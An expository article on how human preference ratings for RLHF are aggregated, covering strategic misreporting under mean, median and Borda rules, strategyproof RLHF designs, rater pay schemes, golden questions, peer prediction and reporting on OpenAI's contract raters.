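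With Nash learning for the whole population, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.28. Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12. Nash learning raised the overall average but left several groups worse off than random serving did. A policy given each person's group memberships reduced the worst-off group's distortion to 1.08. That policy can serve different people different coffees, so its advantage over Nash learning comes partly from personalisation, and a team that must give everyone the same answer could not get all of that advantage. Random serving did well partly because none of the coffees was a terrible choice. In a parallel test with six written answers, two of them factually wrong, and ratings generated by a language model, choosing at random gave a distortion of 1.74.

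### Findings from existing feedback data

Filtering raters is one of the simplest rule changes a team can test on old data. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many ratings don't express a stable opinion. In one dataset, they found a rater who had scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

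To see how much such raters affect the combined result, they used harm ratings from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which people in the US scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater, they divided the variance of the scores within a theme by the variance of a random selection of that person's scores. A rater with a low ratio counts as consistent. They split the raters at the median ratio, drew five at a time from each half and from the full panel, and called a prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50.

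Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority label on 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by over 13 points. Both figures call for some caution. In their appendix, they list 17 flipped prompts when only the consistent half of the raters voted and 11 when only the inconsistent half did, but they don't connect either count to the 18.6%. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves' average ratings (13.19 points). If the halves are the same size and rated the same prompts, removing one moves the overall mean by half the gap, or about 6.6 points.

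The direction of the change is clearer than its size. The consistent raters gave higher harm scores, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. The filter therefore makes the panel's ratings stricter as well as removing random error. It is hard to say whether the stricter ratings are more accurate, because two prompts on the same theme can differ a great deal in severity, and a rater who notices the difference may look inconsistent by this measure. Panels of five also produce some flips by chance, and a comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many. Ghafouri and colleagues do not establish whether the filter improves a reward model.

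The benefit of a better rule also depends on the scale that raters use. Kagrecha and colleagues asked 39 people in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics at family gatherings, with answers from −5 to 5. They then used the answers of a few people in one half of the panel to predict the spread of answers in the other half. They compared a simple average, adjusted towards the typical distribution of answers, with a small neural network trained to combine the answers.

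On the 11-point scale, the network needed 54% fewer raters to match the average. With the answers grouped into five categories, it needed 44% fewer. With only two categories, the difference almost disappeared, and the network needed about 17 raters to match the average of 18 raters. To estimate how many people score above a given point, an average uses only whether each rater is above or below it, while the network can also use how far away they are. For example, if one person is usually harsh, a mildly negative score from them may mean that most others will be positive. A two-point scale discards that distance, so a better rule has little extra information to use.

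The saving is smaller on the task that matters for RLHF. Using loss functions like those for reward models, Kagrecha and colleagues found that the network needed 36% fewer raters on an 11-point scale and 29% fewer on a five-point scale. Training the network also takes extra ratings, so in their example of 10,000 items on a five-point scale, the total falls from 200,000 to 160,000, a saving of 20%. They did not train reward models on the results. The network could also learn each person's habits because the same people answered every question, which is unusual in feedback projects. Their confidence intervals come from drawing different subsets of the same 20 input raters, so the intervals don't show how much the savings would vary with a new panel.

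Siththaranjan and colleagues applied re-aggregation to a reward model. They trained it on a public Anthropic dataset in which half the comparisons were judged on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, with no labels to distinguish them. The model predicted a range of possible scores for each response rather than a single score. They tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. With the ordinary scoring method, the model scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 32% of the prompts. When they used a score near the bottom of the predicted range, this fell to 13%, and the model was just as accurate at recognising helpful answers to harmless prompts. The comparisons and the fitted model were the same in both cases, so the whole difference is an aggregation effect. However, the conflict in this dataset came from different instructions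 rather than from differences between people, and a standard reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons scored the harmful answer higher on only 25% of the prompts.

### What the old ratings cannot show

All of these calculations assume that people would have given the same ratings under every rule. Kagrecha and colleagues, for instance, got their two-point ratings by converting answers from the 11-point scale, but someone with only two options might have thought about the question differently. The raters in the harm dataset also didn't know that anyone might discard their answers for being inconsistent.

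Re-aggregation gives Y(B, A), but a team that plans to announce rule B needs Y(B, B). The two differed by 3 points in the earlier five-rater example. The example with options A, B and C assumes sincere rankings, but the three raters who favour A could make it win the Borda count by ranking option B last. Resampling raters does not correct for this, because everyone in a resampled panel answered with the old rule in mind.

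## Predicting misreports by raters who care how the model behaves

Some raters have an outcome incentive, meaning that they want the trained model to behave in a particular way and misreporting may help them get it. Tactical voters have the same incentive, and economists have worked out how it affects votes under many voting rules. A team can use these results to predict which ratings will change when it announces a new rule, and in which direction.

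### Extreme ratings under a mean

Suppose n raters score a response from 0 to 10 and the team has announced a mean. Each rater has an ideal result, b. If the other raters' scores add up to S, a rater who reports s produces a result of (S + s) / n. The result equals b when

s = n × b − S

If this number lies on the scale, it is the rater's best report. If it is above 10, the rater cannot reach the ideal and gets closest by reporting 10. If it is below 0, the best report is 0. In a panel of five where the other four scores add up to 20, a rater with an ideal of 4.5 should report 2.5. A rater with an ideal of 8 would need to report 20, so reports 10.

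Renault and Trannoy (2005), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, worked out the equilibrium when everyone reasons like this, meaning a set of reports that no rater would want to change alone. If the equilibrium result is y, anyone whose ideal is above y must already be reporting 10, because otherwise a higher report would bring the result closer to that ideal. Likewise, anyone whose ideal is below y must be reporting 0. Only a rater whose ideal is exactly y can report something in between, so if all the ideals differ, at most one rater does.

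They also proved that there is only one equilibrium result. When all raters have equal weight, it is the median of their n ideals combined with n − 1 evenly spaced points. With five raters and a scale from 0 to 10, those points are 2, 4, 6 and 8. The raters in the earlier example have ideals of 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9, so the median of all nine numbers is 4, which is also the mean of their exaggerated ratings of 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10. In a large panel, the result is roughly the score y at which a share y/10 of the raters have ideals above y. If 30% want a 9 and 70% want a 2, strategic raters produce a mean of about 3, and sincere raters would produce 4.1.

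Extreme ratings do not always change the result. In an example from Renault and Trannoy, four raters have ideals of 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. They report 0, 0, 10 and 10, but the mean is still 5, as it would be if they had rated sincerely. A team that looked only at the mean would find no incentive effect, even though every rater misreported, so it should also compare the spread of the ratings.

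The prediction also depends on how many raters respond to the incentive. In the example with sincere scores of 3, 6 and 6, the first rater lowered the mean from 5 to 4 by reporting 0. If the other two expect this, they can each report 9, which raises the mean to 6, one point above the sincere mean.

The mean report also depends on the ends of the scale. If the team let the five raters report up to 20 and their ideals stayed the same, they would report 0, 0, 0, 20 and 20. The mean would double to 8, while the mean of their sincere ratings would still be 4.6. Renault and Trannoy consider a cap on votes partly to stop a minority that wants a high result from raising it too much.

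### Why a median removes the motive

Now suppose the team announces that it will use the median. If a rater's ideal is above the median, raising the report changes nothing, because the rating is already in the upper half. Lowering it either changes nothing or moves the median further from the ideal. The reverse holds for a rater whose ideal is below the median, and a rater whose ideal is the median already has the best result. A sincere rating is therefore a best report whatever the others do.

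The argument assumes that raters have single-peaked preferences, meaning that each has one ideal point and likes results less the further they lie from it in either direction. In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Moulin (1980) showed what strategyproofness requires under this assumption. If a rule uses only the ideal points of n people, treats everyone alike and never chooses a result when everyone prefers the same alternative, it is strategyproof only if it takes the median of those ideal points and n − 1 fixed points.

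This connects the median to Renault and Trannoy's formula, which has the same form. A team could announce that it will take the median of the five ratings and the fixed scores 2, 4, 6 and 8. The result would be 4, the same as when strategic raters expect a mean, but no rater would have a reason to exaggerate, so the team would collect sincere ratings.

The assumption of a single peak can fail. For example, a rater might want a model to answer a sensitive question fully, see a refusal as acceptable, and consider half an answer the worst outcome. Suppose two other raters report 0 and 5 on a scale from refusal (0) to a full answer (10). If the first rater reports 10, the median is 5, the half answer, so this rater would prefer to report 0 and bring the median to 0.

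Raters can also gain by misreporting when their number is even and the team averages the two middle scores. If two raters want results of 4 and 6, honest reports give 5, but the first rater can get 4 by reporting 2. Using the lower of the two middle scores removes this incentive.

A more serious difficulty is that raters may care which response wins rather than what score it gets. Suppose three raters score two responses:

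| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| First rater | 7 | 6 |
| Second rater | 5 | 8 |
| Third rater | 9 | 10 |
| Median | 7 | 8 |

B wins, although the first rater prefers A. If that rater gives A a 10 instead of a 7, A's median rises to 9 and A wins. The median is strategyproof for the score of each response, but not for the ranking, which often affects the trained policy more.

Even when nobody can gain by misreporting under a median, some people may lose nothing by it. Puppe and Rollmann (2021) point out in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* that if all the voters propose the same result, no single voter can change it, even if nobody likes it. Voters' behavior is therefore harder to predict precisely under a median than under a mean, and the voters in their laboratory experiment were often not sincere.

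### Results with several dimensions

A result may also have several parts, such as separate scores for helpfulness and safety. Taking the median of each part works if the team can pair any helpfulness score with any safety score, and raters want each score close to their ideal whatever the other score is. It can fail when one score limits the other.

Puppe and Rollmann give an example in which five people divide a budget of 100 among three projects. A team would face the same problem if its raters decided how much weight training should give to helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. The rule takes the median for each project and scales the medians to add up to 100. The five ideals are (20, 20, 60), (10, 65, 25), (10, 8, 82), (70, 10, 20) and (5, 10, 85), so the medians are 10, 10 and 60, which scale up to 12.5, 12.5 and 75. If the first person instead reports (35, 35, 30), the medians become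 10, 10 and 30, which scale up to 20, 20 and 60, that person's ideal.

Another option is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reported points. In *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) studied how much one person can gain by misreporting under this rule. They took the distance between the result and the person's ideal after a sincere report, and divided it by the same distance after a misreport. They constructed cases in which this ratio has no upper limit. But in large groups whose reports come independently from a smooth distribution, the ratio is very likely to stay below a fixed bound. The bound is weaker if people care most about the dimensions on which they are most divided. Strategic reports also tend to exaggerate those divisions, which gives everyone else more reason to misreport in the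 same way.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

These failures are examples of a general limit. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that if a rule involves no chance, can produce three or more outcomes and allows every possible ranking of them, it is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which the same person's favourite always wins.

A team can avoid the theorem's result by relaxing one of its conditions. Taking the median is strategyproof when preferences are single-peaked. With only two outcomes, a majority vote is strategyproof, because switching sides can only help the outcome a rater likes less. The team can also draw a rater at random and follow that person's choice, so that a misreport can only hurt the rater who makes it.

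The theorem shows that under any other rule, some rater on some possible panel could gain by misreporting, but not how often raters on real panels could do so or whether they would notice the opportunity.

### Pairwise comparisons

Raters who only choose between two responses can't exaggerate an answer, but they can answer falsely about one pair to affect the ranking of another. A pooled Bradley-Terry fit sets B's reward using every comparison that involves B, so a rater who wants A to beat B can also lower B's reward by choosing C over B, even if they prefer B. Siththaranjan and colleagues drew this conclusion from their proof that the fit ranks responses by Borda count.

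In the earlier example, three raters rank A over B over C and two rank B over C over A. B wins if they are sincere, by 7 points to A's 6. Now suppose the three A supporters place B last:

A = 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6

C = 3 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 5

B = 3 × 0 + 2 × 2 = 4

A wins. Each supporter changed only one of three answers, choosing C over B, and still truthfully chose A over both. With C set to 0, the fitted reward for A falls from 1.24 to 0.27, but B's falls from 1.55 to −0.27. A would also have won with two false answers, and one would have produced a tie.

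The two B supporters can respond by ranking C first, since they prefer C to A. The winner then depends on what both groups do:

| | B supporters are sincere | B supporters rank C first and B second |
|---|---|---|
| A supporters are sincere | B wins | A wins |
| A supporters place B last | A wins | C wins |

If both groups misreport, C wins, even though all five raters think it is worse than B. None of the four combinations is stable, because one group would always want to change its rankings after seeing the other's. Theory predicts a single result for a mean, but to predict the result of a Borda count, a team also needs to know what the groups expect of each other.

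These misreports can also mislead a team that re-aggregates its ratings. Suppose it is considering a switch from Borda count to majority comparison. Developers often make this switch without describing it as one. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out, reducing the labels on each pair to a majority vote before fitting the reward model ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. Under an announced majority rule, nobody in this example can gain by misreporting. The A supporters already have their favourite, and the other two cannot overturn a majority of three. If the B supporters are sincere throughout, the four outcomes are:

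| | Rankings under an announced Borda count: B placed last by three | Rankings under an announced majority rule: sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Team applies Borda count | A | B |
| Team applies majority comparison | A | A |

With sincere rankings, a majority rule would choose A and Borda count would not. But the A supporters' misreports made A win under Borda count too. If the team re-aggregated the old rankings, both rules would choose A, and the team would wrongly conclude that there is no aggregation effect.

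### How strongly the policy follows the reward

The A supporters gain only if the policy reacts strongly enough to the change in rewards. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, studied a model that chooses between two responses with the probabilities predicted by the pooled fit. They proved that the pooled fit is strategyproof if the mix of pairs is the same in use as in training, raters always choose the response they prefer, and raters' preferences are linear in the features the fit uses.

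The A, B, C example shows why. The fit matches each response's predicted number of wins to its actual number, and the A supporters' misreport leaves A's wins unchanged. Over the three pairs, the model would choose A 40% of the time with or without the misreport. B's share would fall from 47% to 27% and C's would rise from 13% to 33%, so the misreport would only shift choices from B to C, which the A supporters like less.

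RLHF usually pushes the policy further towards high rewards. Suppose the starting model gives all three responses equally often, and training multiplies the probability of each by exp(λr), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model means a higher λ. If the A supporters value A, B and C at 9, 7 and 2, the misreport lowers the average value they get from 7.2 to 6.2 when λ is 1, but raises it from 7.1 to 8.6 when λ is 10. Misreporting starts to benefit them at a λ of about 4.5. Two teams could therefore announce the same rule to the same raters and give them opposite incentives, because one sets a weaker drift penalty.

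### Strategyproof RLHF

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) defines the problem in terms of the final policy. In its model, each rater has a personal reward function and answers a fixed set of comparisons. A sincere rater chooses with the Bradley-Terry probabilities that follow from this function, and a strategic rater answers as if they had a different one. An RLHF method is strategyproof if, whatever data the other raters provide, no rater can expect a better policy, judged by their true reward function, by answering from a false one.

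The definition covers exaggerating the strength of a preference over many comparisons, which a rater can't do in a single one. A rater with a mild preference for one kind of response might sincerely choose it in 73% of comparisons. If they choose it every time instead, they look like someone with a very strong preference, and a reward model fitted to their answers will give that kind of response a larger weight.

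Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response. In one of their examples, response a has features (½, ½) and response b has (¾, 0). One rater values only the first feature and the other only the second. The total reward is 1 for a and ¾ for b, so a method that maximises the total chooses a, and the first rater gets ½. If the first rater pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, the reported total for a falls to ½. The method then chooses b, which gives the first rater ¾ and the other rater nothing. A similar misreport works against a method that maximises the reward of the worst-off rater.

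In the worst case, one strategic rater can do almost unlimited damage. Suppose four raters each put a weight of 1 on a feature that only response a has. A fifth gets nothing from a and a tiny benefit from b, which also has a lot of a feature nobody cares about. By claiming a weight of just over 4 on this irrelevant feature, the fifth rater makes b win, and the total reward falls from 4 to almost nothing. This works only if the method accepts one reported preference as strong as the other four combined. Capping each rater's total weight would prevent this case, though not every misreport.

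Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any strategyproof RLHF method (one that guarantees sincere feedback) achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, where k is the number of raters. They treated the choice of policy as an election and applied the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, along with a later version for rules that use chance. Suppose each of five raters has a different favourite response, worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to the others, and all five value a compromise response at 0.99. A dictatorship chooses one rater's favourite, for a total reward of about 1, while the compromise would give 4.95.

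Real panels may be far from this worst case. Wojtowicz and colleagues applied a strategyproof rule that follows one randomly drawn rater to data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. The rule lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare, although its worst-case loss has no upper limit. They calculated the loss from preferences fitted to a few features, so the result depends on how well those features describe what people want.

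### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

To avoid the factor of k, Kleine Buening and colleagues add assumptions and settle for a method that is approximately strategyproof. They call it the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of feature weights that makes a rater's recorded choices most probable. The method has five steps:

1. Fit a separate set of feature weights to each rater's comparisons.
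2. Draw a confidence region around each estimate, containing the weights that are plausible given the data. More comparisons make the region smaller.
3. Take the median weight for each feature across raters. Repeat this for every combination of plausible weights, which gives a set of possible medians.
4. For each policy, find the lowest reward it would get under any of these medians.
5. Choose the policy for which this lowest reward is highest.

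Besides linear rewards, the method assumes that the policy can set the average amount of each feature independently. The best policy then maximizes every feature with a positive median weight and minimizes every feature with a negative one. Only the sign of the median matters, so the method is close to a majority vote on whether each feature is good or bad. A rater who likes a feature cannot get more of it by claiming to dislike it. They may exaggerate how much they like it, but Kleine Buening and colleagues show that this does not harm the policy.

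In practice the estimates contain errors, which leave raters a small incentive to misreport. The upper bound on a rater's gain from misreporting halves when each rater provides four times as many comparisons. The bound holds only if each rater's comparisons cover all the features well, because a misreport could lead to a policy very different from the best one.

The independence assumption is hard to satisfy for language models. An answer can't be both as short and as detailed as possible, and when features trade off like this, taking the median of each feature can fail in the same way as in the budget example.

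Kleine Buening and colleagues also claim that the policy approaches the best possible average reward as the number of raters and comparisons grows. The proof assumes that the median of the raters' weights approaches their mean in a large panel, which is not true of every population. If 60% of people put a weight of −1 on a feature and 40% put a weight of 4 on it, the mean is 1 and the median is −1, however many raters the team recruits. The method would then remove a feature that raises average welfare, as in the Pell Grant example. They did not test any of this on human raters, so the method is best regarded as a theoretical design.

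### Whether ordinary raters have a reason to misreport

These predictions all assume that raters care how the model behaves and understand how to influence it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes raters as strategic "once they understand the aggregation rule". But understanding the rule isn't enough if a rater has little influence or doesn't care what the model does.

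A single rater's influence on the mean falls quickly as the panel grows. Moving a rating from 5 to 10 shifts the mean by 5/n, which is a full point with five raters, 0.01 with 500, and about 0.002 with the 2,387 raters whose comparisons of language model responses Wojtowicz and colleagues used. If strategic reporting had no drawbacks, an extreme rating would still be the best report, since even a tiny gain is better than none. But El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that it does have drawbacks, such as the effort of gathering information and the risk of exposure. A paid rater working through hundreds of items would hardly accept these for a hundredth of a point.

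What raters need to know to misreport effectively depends on the aggregation rule. Under a mean, most raters only need to guess whether the result will be above or below their ideal. Under a Borda count, they have to know which responses are close rivals. With a pooled reward model, they also have to guess how a false answer on one prompt will affect the model's behaviour on others. Raters are unlikely to manage this if the team has never disclosed its rule.

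Some raters may have no stable preference to promote, only what Ghafouri and colleagues call "non-attitudes". A rater who invents an opinion on the spot has no preferred result to pull the panel towards. Ratings clustered at the ends of a scale are therefore weak evidence of strategic misreporting, because careless raters or a confusing question could also produce them.

Outcome incentives probably have almost no effect on a large panel of paid raters who don't know the rule. This prediction is less reliable if the team announces a simple rule, because many small misreports can add up. If the panel of five had 100 copies of each rater, each person would have almost no influence, but exaggeration by all 500 would still move the mean from 4.6 to 4. A campaign that persuaded 100 of the 500 to report 10 instead of 5 would raise the mean by one point.

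Outcome incentives should be strongest where raters have both influence and a reason to disagree. A specialist who rates a topic alone has complete influence but no other ratings to offset, so a sincere rating is best. By contrast, five doctors who rate medical answers each control a fifth of the mean, may have firm views on a disputed treatment, and can probably guess what the others think.

Public input processes carry several risks of misreporting, even when many people take part. Participants often volunteer because they care about the outcome, and organisers who want transparency have to explain how they will combine the answers. El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect activists, companies and politicians to try to influence systems that recommend or remove content, and such groups can coordinate their members' answers. If the organisers announce that they will average the answers, exaggeration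 should appear first on the most contested questions, where many participants expect a result far from the one they want.

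## Predicting misreports by raters whose pay or weight depends on agreement

A rater who doesn't care how the model behaves may still care about her pay and getting more work. Preference questions rarely have a right answer, so teams often compare her ratings with the rest of the panel's. The aggregation rule then produces the label and also sets the standard for judging each rater, so changing the rule changes which ratings are rewarded.

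When a team pays a rater for agreeing with other raters, her own opinion affects her best report only by informing what she expects them to say. Suppose she thinks a response deserves a 6 and expects the other four raters to report 2, 2, 2 and 9. If the team pays her for closeness to their mean, her best report is 3.75. If it pays her for closeness to their median, her best report is 2.

A rater with the same opinion but an outcome incentive would exaggerate under a mean and rate sincerely under a median.

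| Rater whose sincere rating is 6 | Report under an announced mean | Report under an announced median |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the panel's result to be 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Earns more for closeness to the others' result | 3.75 | 2 |

Switching from the mean to the median eliminates the first rater's misreport but increases the second's from 2.25 points to 4. A team that chooses the median because it is strategyproof should therefore make sure that no rater's pay depends on how close their report is to the median.

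The misreport may not change the label. If the other four raters don't change their ratings, the median of all five is 2 whether the paid rater reports 6, 3.75 or 2. Re-aggregating the old ratings would therefore predict the new label exactly. But her dissent has disappeared from the data, so anyone who later uses the spread of ratings to find contested responses will be misled.

If the team pays all five raters this way, any number can be an equilibrium if they all report it, because no rater gains by reporting a different one. They could settle on 5 for every response. The payment formula also matters when a rater is unsure what the others will report. Suppose she thinks their result has a 60% chance of being 3 and a 40% chance of being 8. If the team deducts pay in proportion to the squared distance, her best report is 5, the average of her forecast. If it deducts pay in proportion to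 the distance, her best report is 3. If a study changes both the payment formula and the aggregation rule, we can't tell which change moved the ratings.

### Outlier removal and reliability weights

A team can create the same pressure without offering a bonus. NVIDIA's recipe keeps the three scores that agree most, so from ratings of 2, 2, 2, 6 and 9 it would discard the 6 and the 9. If raters whose scores are often discarded also lose work, the rater who sincerely thinks the answer is a 6 has a reason to report 2. She could safely report 6 if the team removed only ratings more than four points from the panel's mean of 4.2. Filtering out inconsistent raters tempts them to give similar prompts the same score without looking closely at them.

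Some systems give more weight to raters who seem reliable. A common method, expectation-maximisation, starts with a guess about each rater's accuracy and uses it to estimate the right answers. It then re-estimates each rater's accuracy from how well she matches those answers, and repeats. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) shows that a rater can raise her weight by siding with the majority. Suppose five raters start with an assumed accuracy of 70%, and four of them choose response A. If the fifth also chooses A, the estimated probability that A is right is 98.6%, and she gets that much credit for accuracy. If she chooses B, the estimate for A is still 92.7%, so her credit is only 7.3%. These figures are the same whether or not A is better.

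### Conforming, saving effort and using AI

A conforming rater reads the responses and forms an opinion, but reports what she expects the panel to say. Her ratings should move towards the announced standard and change when the standard does.

Other raters save effort by not forming an opinion at all. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe this with a single number, η, the share of comparisons that a rater treats carefully. On the rest she chooses at random. If a share p of careful people would prefer A, the share of recorded choices for A is

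½ + η(p − ½)

With p = 0.8 and η = 0.6, that is 68%. The reward difference in a Bradley-Terry fit falls from 1.39 to 0.75, although the raters' opinions have not changed.

Agreement pay does little to prevent guessing on close comparisons. If 70% of people prefer A, two careful raters drawn at random agree 58% of the time, and a rater who guesses agrees with anyone 50% of the time. At 10 cents per agreement, careful reading earns her 0.8 cents more per item than guessing. On a graded scale, if the panel gives most responses a 5, she can earn much of the bonus by always reporting 5 without reading anything.

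A rater can also hand the task to an AI system, which may improve the labels on some tasks. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes how a large preference dataset was built, found that people who used language models to help check facts did better than people working alone, particularly on objective tasks. But it also found that different language models had strong biases. Raters who consult the same model will share its biases and agree with each other, and agreement pay rewards them for this. Taking the median protects a panel from one extreme rater, but not from a majority who copy the same model. If three of five raters copy a model's score of 7 and the other two report 2 and 3, the mean is 5.2 and the median is 7.

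### OpenAI's contract raters in September 2026

Recent reporting partly describes what professional raters are paid to do and what can get them dismissed. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes a project in which hundreds of contract raters read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. A rater reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user wants, then rates and critiques a set of responses. Clubic, a French technology site, gives further details from the same investigation. Raters compare four responses and note at least three points on which they meet or miss the intended behaviour. They score each response from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve). One rater in North America reported earning over $50 an hour.

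According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, the internal materials set targets such as less sycophancy, fewer emojis and more restrained language. A sincere rating here is therefore an honest judgement of how well the response meets the guide, not simply a report of the rater's own tastes. A rater who likes emojis but marks them down because the guide says to is not misreporting.

A second article, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), reported that employers had dismissed several raters for using AI. Some OpenAI projects involve more than 10,000 raters, some of whom review the others' work. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast completion. Their instructions forbid AI-detection software, described as unreliable, and tell them not to explain their suspicions, because raters who know the signs can hide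 them more easily. One rater who had been caught said they had needed "a little boost" and felt no joy in the work.

One rater told Cox that AI use is "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". If that is right, these raters have more to fear from seeming careless or seeming to use AI than from disagreeing with a panel, and switching from a mean to a median would hardly change their incentives. They might respond to the checks instead, for example by waiting before submitting an answer. The evidence comes from a few anonymous raters and leaked documents, so it can't show how common any of this is.

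Another rater, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to choosing responses at random or picking the worst one to sabotage the training. Choosing at random saves effort, and sabotage reflects an unusual outcome incentive. The rater doubted that their choices made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too.

### Known answers and repeated questions

One remedy is to mix in questions whose answers the team already knows, often called golden questions, and pay raters for getting those right instead of for agreeing with the panel. Raters then have no payment incentive to change their ratings when the aggregation rule changes.

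Liu and colleagues show why the choice of questions matters. When an expert checks a rater's comparisons, the probability that they agree is

(1 + c̄η) / 2

where c̄ is the average of 4(p − ½)(q − ½) over the questions, p is the probability that a careful rater chooses the first response, and q is the probability that the expert does. On close comparisons c̄ is near zero, and careful raters look much like careless ones.

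Liu and colleagues propose asking the same rater the same question twice. If a careful rater contradicts herself with probability δ/2, her two answers match with probability

½ + η(1 − δ) / 2

This doesn't depend on whether she agrees with anyone else. The next table gives the expected agreement rate for three raters, with δ = 0.1.

| Check | Always careful | Careful 80% of the time | Always guesses |
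|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, close comparisons (p = q = 0.7) | 58% | 56.4% | 50% |
| Expert, clear comparisons (p = q = 0.95) | 90.5% | 82.4% | 50% |
| Same question twice | 95% | 86% | 50% |

Suppose the team wants at most a 5% chance of passing the rater who is careful 80% of the time, and at least an 80% chance of passing the one who is always careful. It would need roughly 6,000 checks on close comparisons, 120 on clear ones and 70 repeated questions. Liu and colleagues used estimated preferences from four real datasets and found that, on three of them, even an ideal expert test would need 100 to 500 checks per rater. They consider that impractical for a rater who completes 1,000 comparisons a week.

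The model assumes that careless raters guess at random, and repeating questions works less well if they don't. A rater who always chooses the longer response will match her earlier answer every time, as will a saboteur who always picks the worse response. A rater who copies from an AI system may come close. Golden questions with clear answers should catch the saboteur, and should also catch the rater who goes by length if the shorter response is often correct. A rater who copies from a capable AI system will probably pass them, so a team worried about copying needs different evidence, such as how long raters take or the comments they write.

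*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends test questions that have highly certain answers and the same format as ordinary questions. The certainty makes c̄ large, and the similar format stops raters from saving their effort for the test questions. In experiments with paid incentives, these questions revealed raters' behaviour better than a standard survey check that tells people to give a particular answer.

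The team also has to decide how pay should depend on the results. Liu and colleagues treat this as a contract between a company that can't observe effort and a rater who finds effort costly. They measure how far the company falls short of what it could achieve if it saw η directly. With n checks, each carrying an amount of information I about η, the shortfall is of the order of

1 / √(I n log n) for a fixed bonus that raters get if they pass a threshold

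1 / (I n) for pay that rises in a straight line with the agreement rate

Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the first shortfall to about 44% of its former size and the second to 25%. They prove that no other kind of contract can improve on the second rate. The result depends on raters being able to choose any level of effort. Earlier research had shown that if raters can choose between only a few levels, the threshold bonus is best and its shortfall shrinks exponentially.

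Golden questions still reward agreement with whoever wrote the answer key. A sincere answer should match the key when the question is about a factual error. But on a disputed matter of tone, the key is just another opinion, and a rater who works out its author's taste may apply that taste to every item instead of their own.

### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

Two other methods use the panel's answers but try to remove the advantage of conforming. Suppose 80% of responses are of a kind that 90% of raters would call good, and the other 20% are of a kind that only 40% would call good. A rater doesn't know which kind she has been given. She should put the chance that another rater will call the response good at 85% if she thinks it is good, and at 60% if she thinks it is bad. A plain agreement bonus therefore gives her a reason to say "good" either way.

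Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, introduced peer prediction. The team turns the rater's answer into a forecast of what another rater will say, and pays for the forecast's accuracy. Here "good" becomes a forecast of 0.85 and "bad" a forecast of 0.6. One possible payment is

1 − (other rater's answer − forecast)²

where the other answer counts as 1 for "good" and 0 for "bad". If the other rater is honest, someone who thinks the response is bad expects 0.76 for saying so and about 0.70 for saying "good". Someone who thinks it is good expects 0.87 for honesty and 0.81 for lying.

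The method requires the team to know these probabilities in advance, and raters to believe the same ones. Raters can also earn more by colluding to agree than by being honest. If everybody always says "good", each rater earns 0.98, compared with an average of 0.85 when everybody is honest, and nobody can earn more by changing only their own answer.

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data*, removed the need for the team to know the probabilities. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The score for answering k is

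ln(actual share who answered k / geometric mean of the predicted shares for k)

An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted, even if only a minority gives it. A second term rewards accurate predictions:

α × sum over all answers j of [actual share of j × ln(own predicted share of j / actual share of j)]

where α is a positive number that sets how much predictions count.

In the same example, take a response that only 40% of a large panel finds good. If everyone answers and predicts honestly, "bad" scores 0.80 and "good" scores −0.54, because "bad" is more common than the panel predicted. A rater who thinks the response is bad can't be sure it is of this kind. Weighing both possibilities, she expects to score 0.28 for "bad" and −0.29 for "good", so she expects to do better by answering honestly. This is because she treats her own reaction as evidence about other people's,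 and so expects it to be more common than the panel as a whole predicts.

Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium in a sufficiently large panel if people start from the same beliefs and those with the same opinion draw the same conclusions from it. He also showed that no other equilibrium gives a higher expected score for the answers themselves, though some can tie with it, such as one in which everyone swaps "good" and "bad". These assumptions are hard to meet in feedback work. Many items have only one rater or a handful, and a rater from an unusual background may know that her reaction is a poor guide to other people's. She would then score higher by reporting the answer that she expects others to underestimate. The extra predictions also take time that the team could have spent on more ratings.

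### Weights that follow past accuracy

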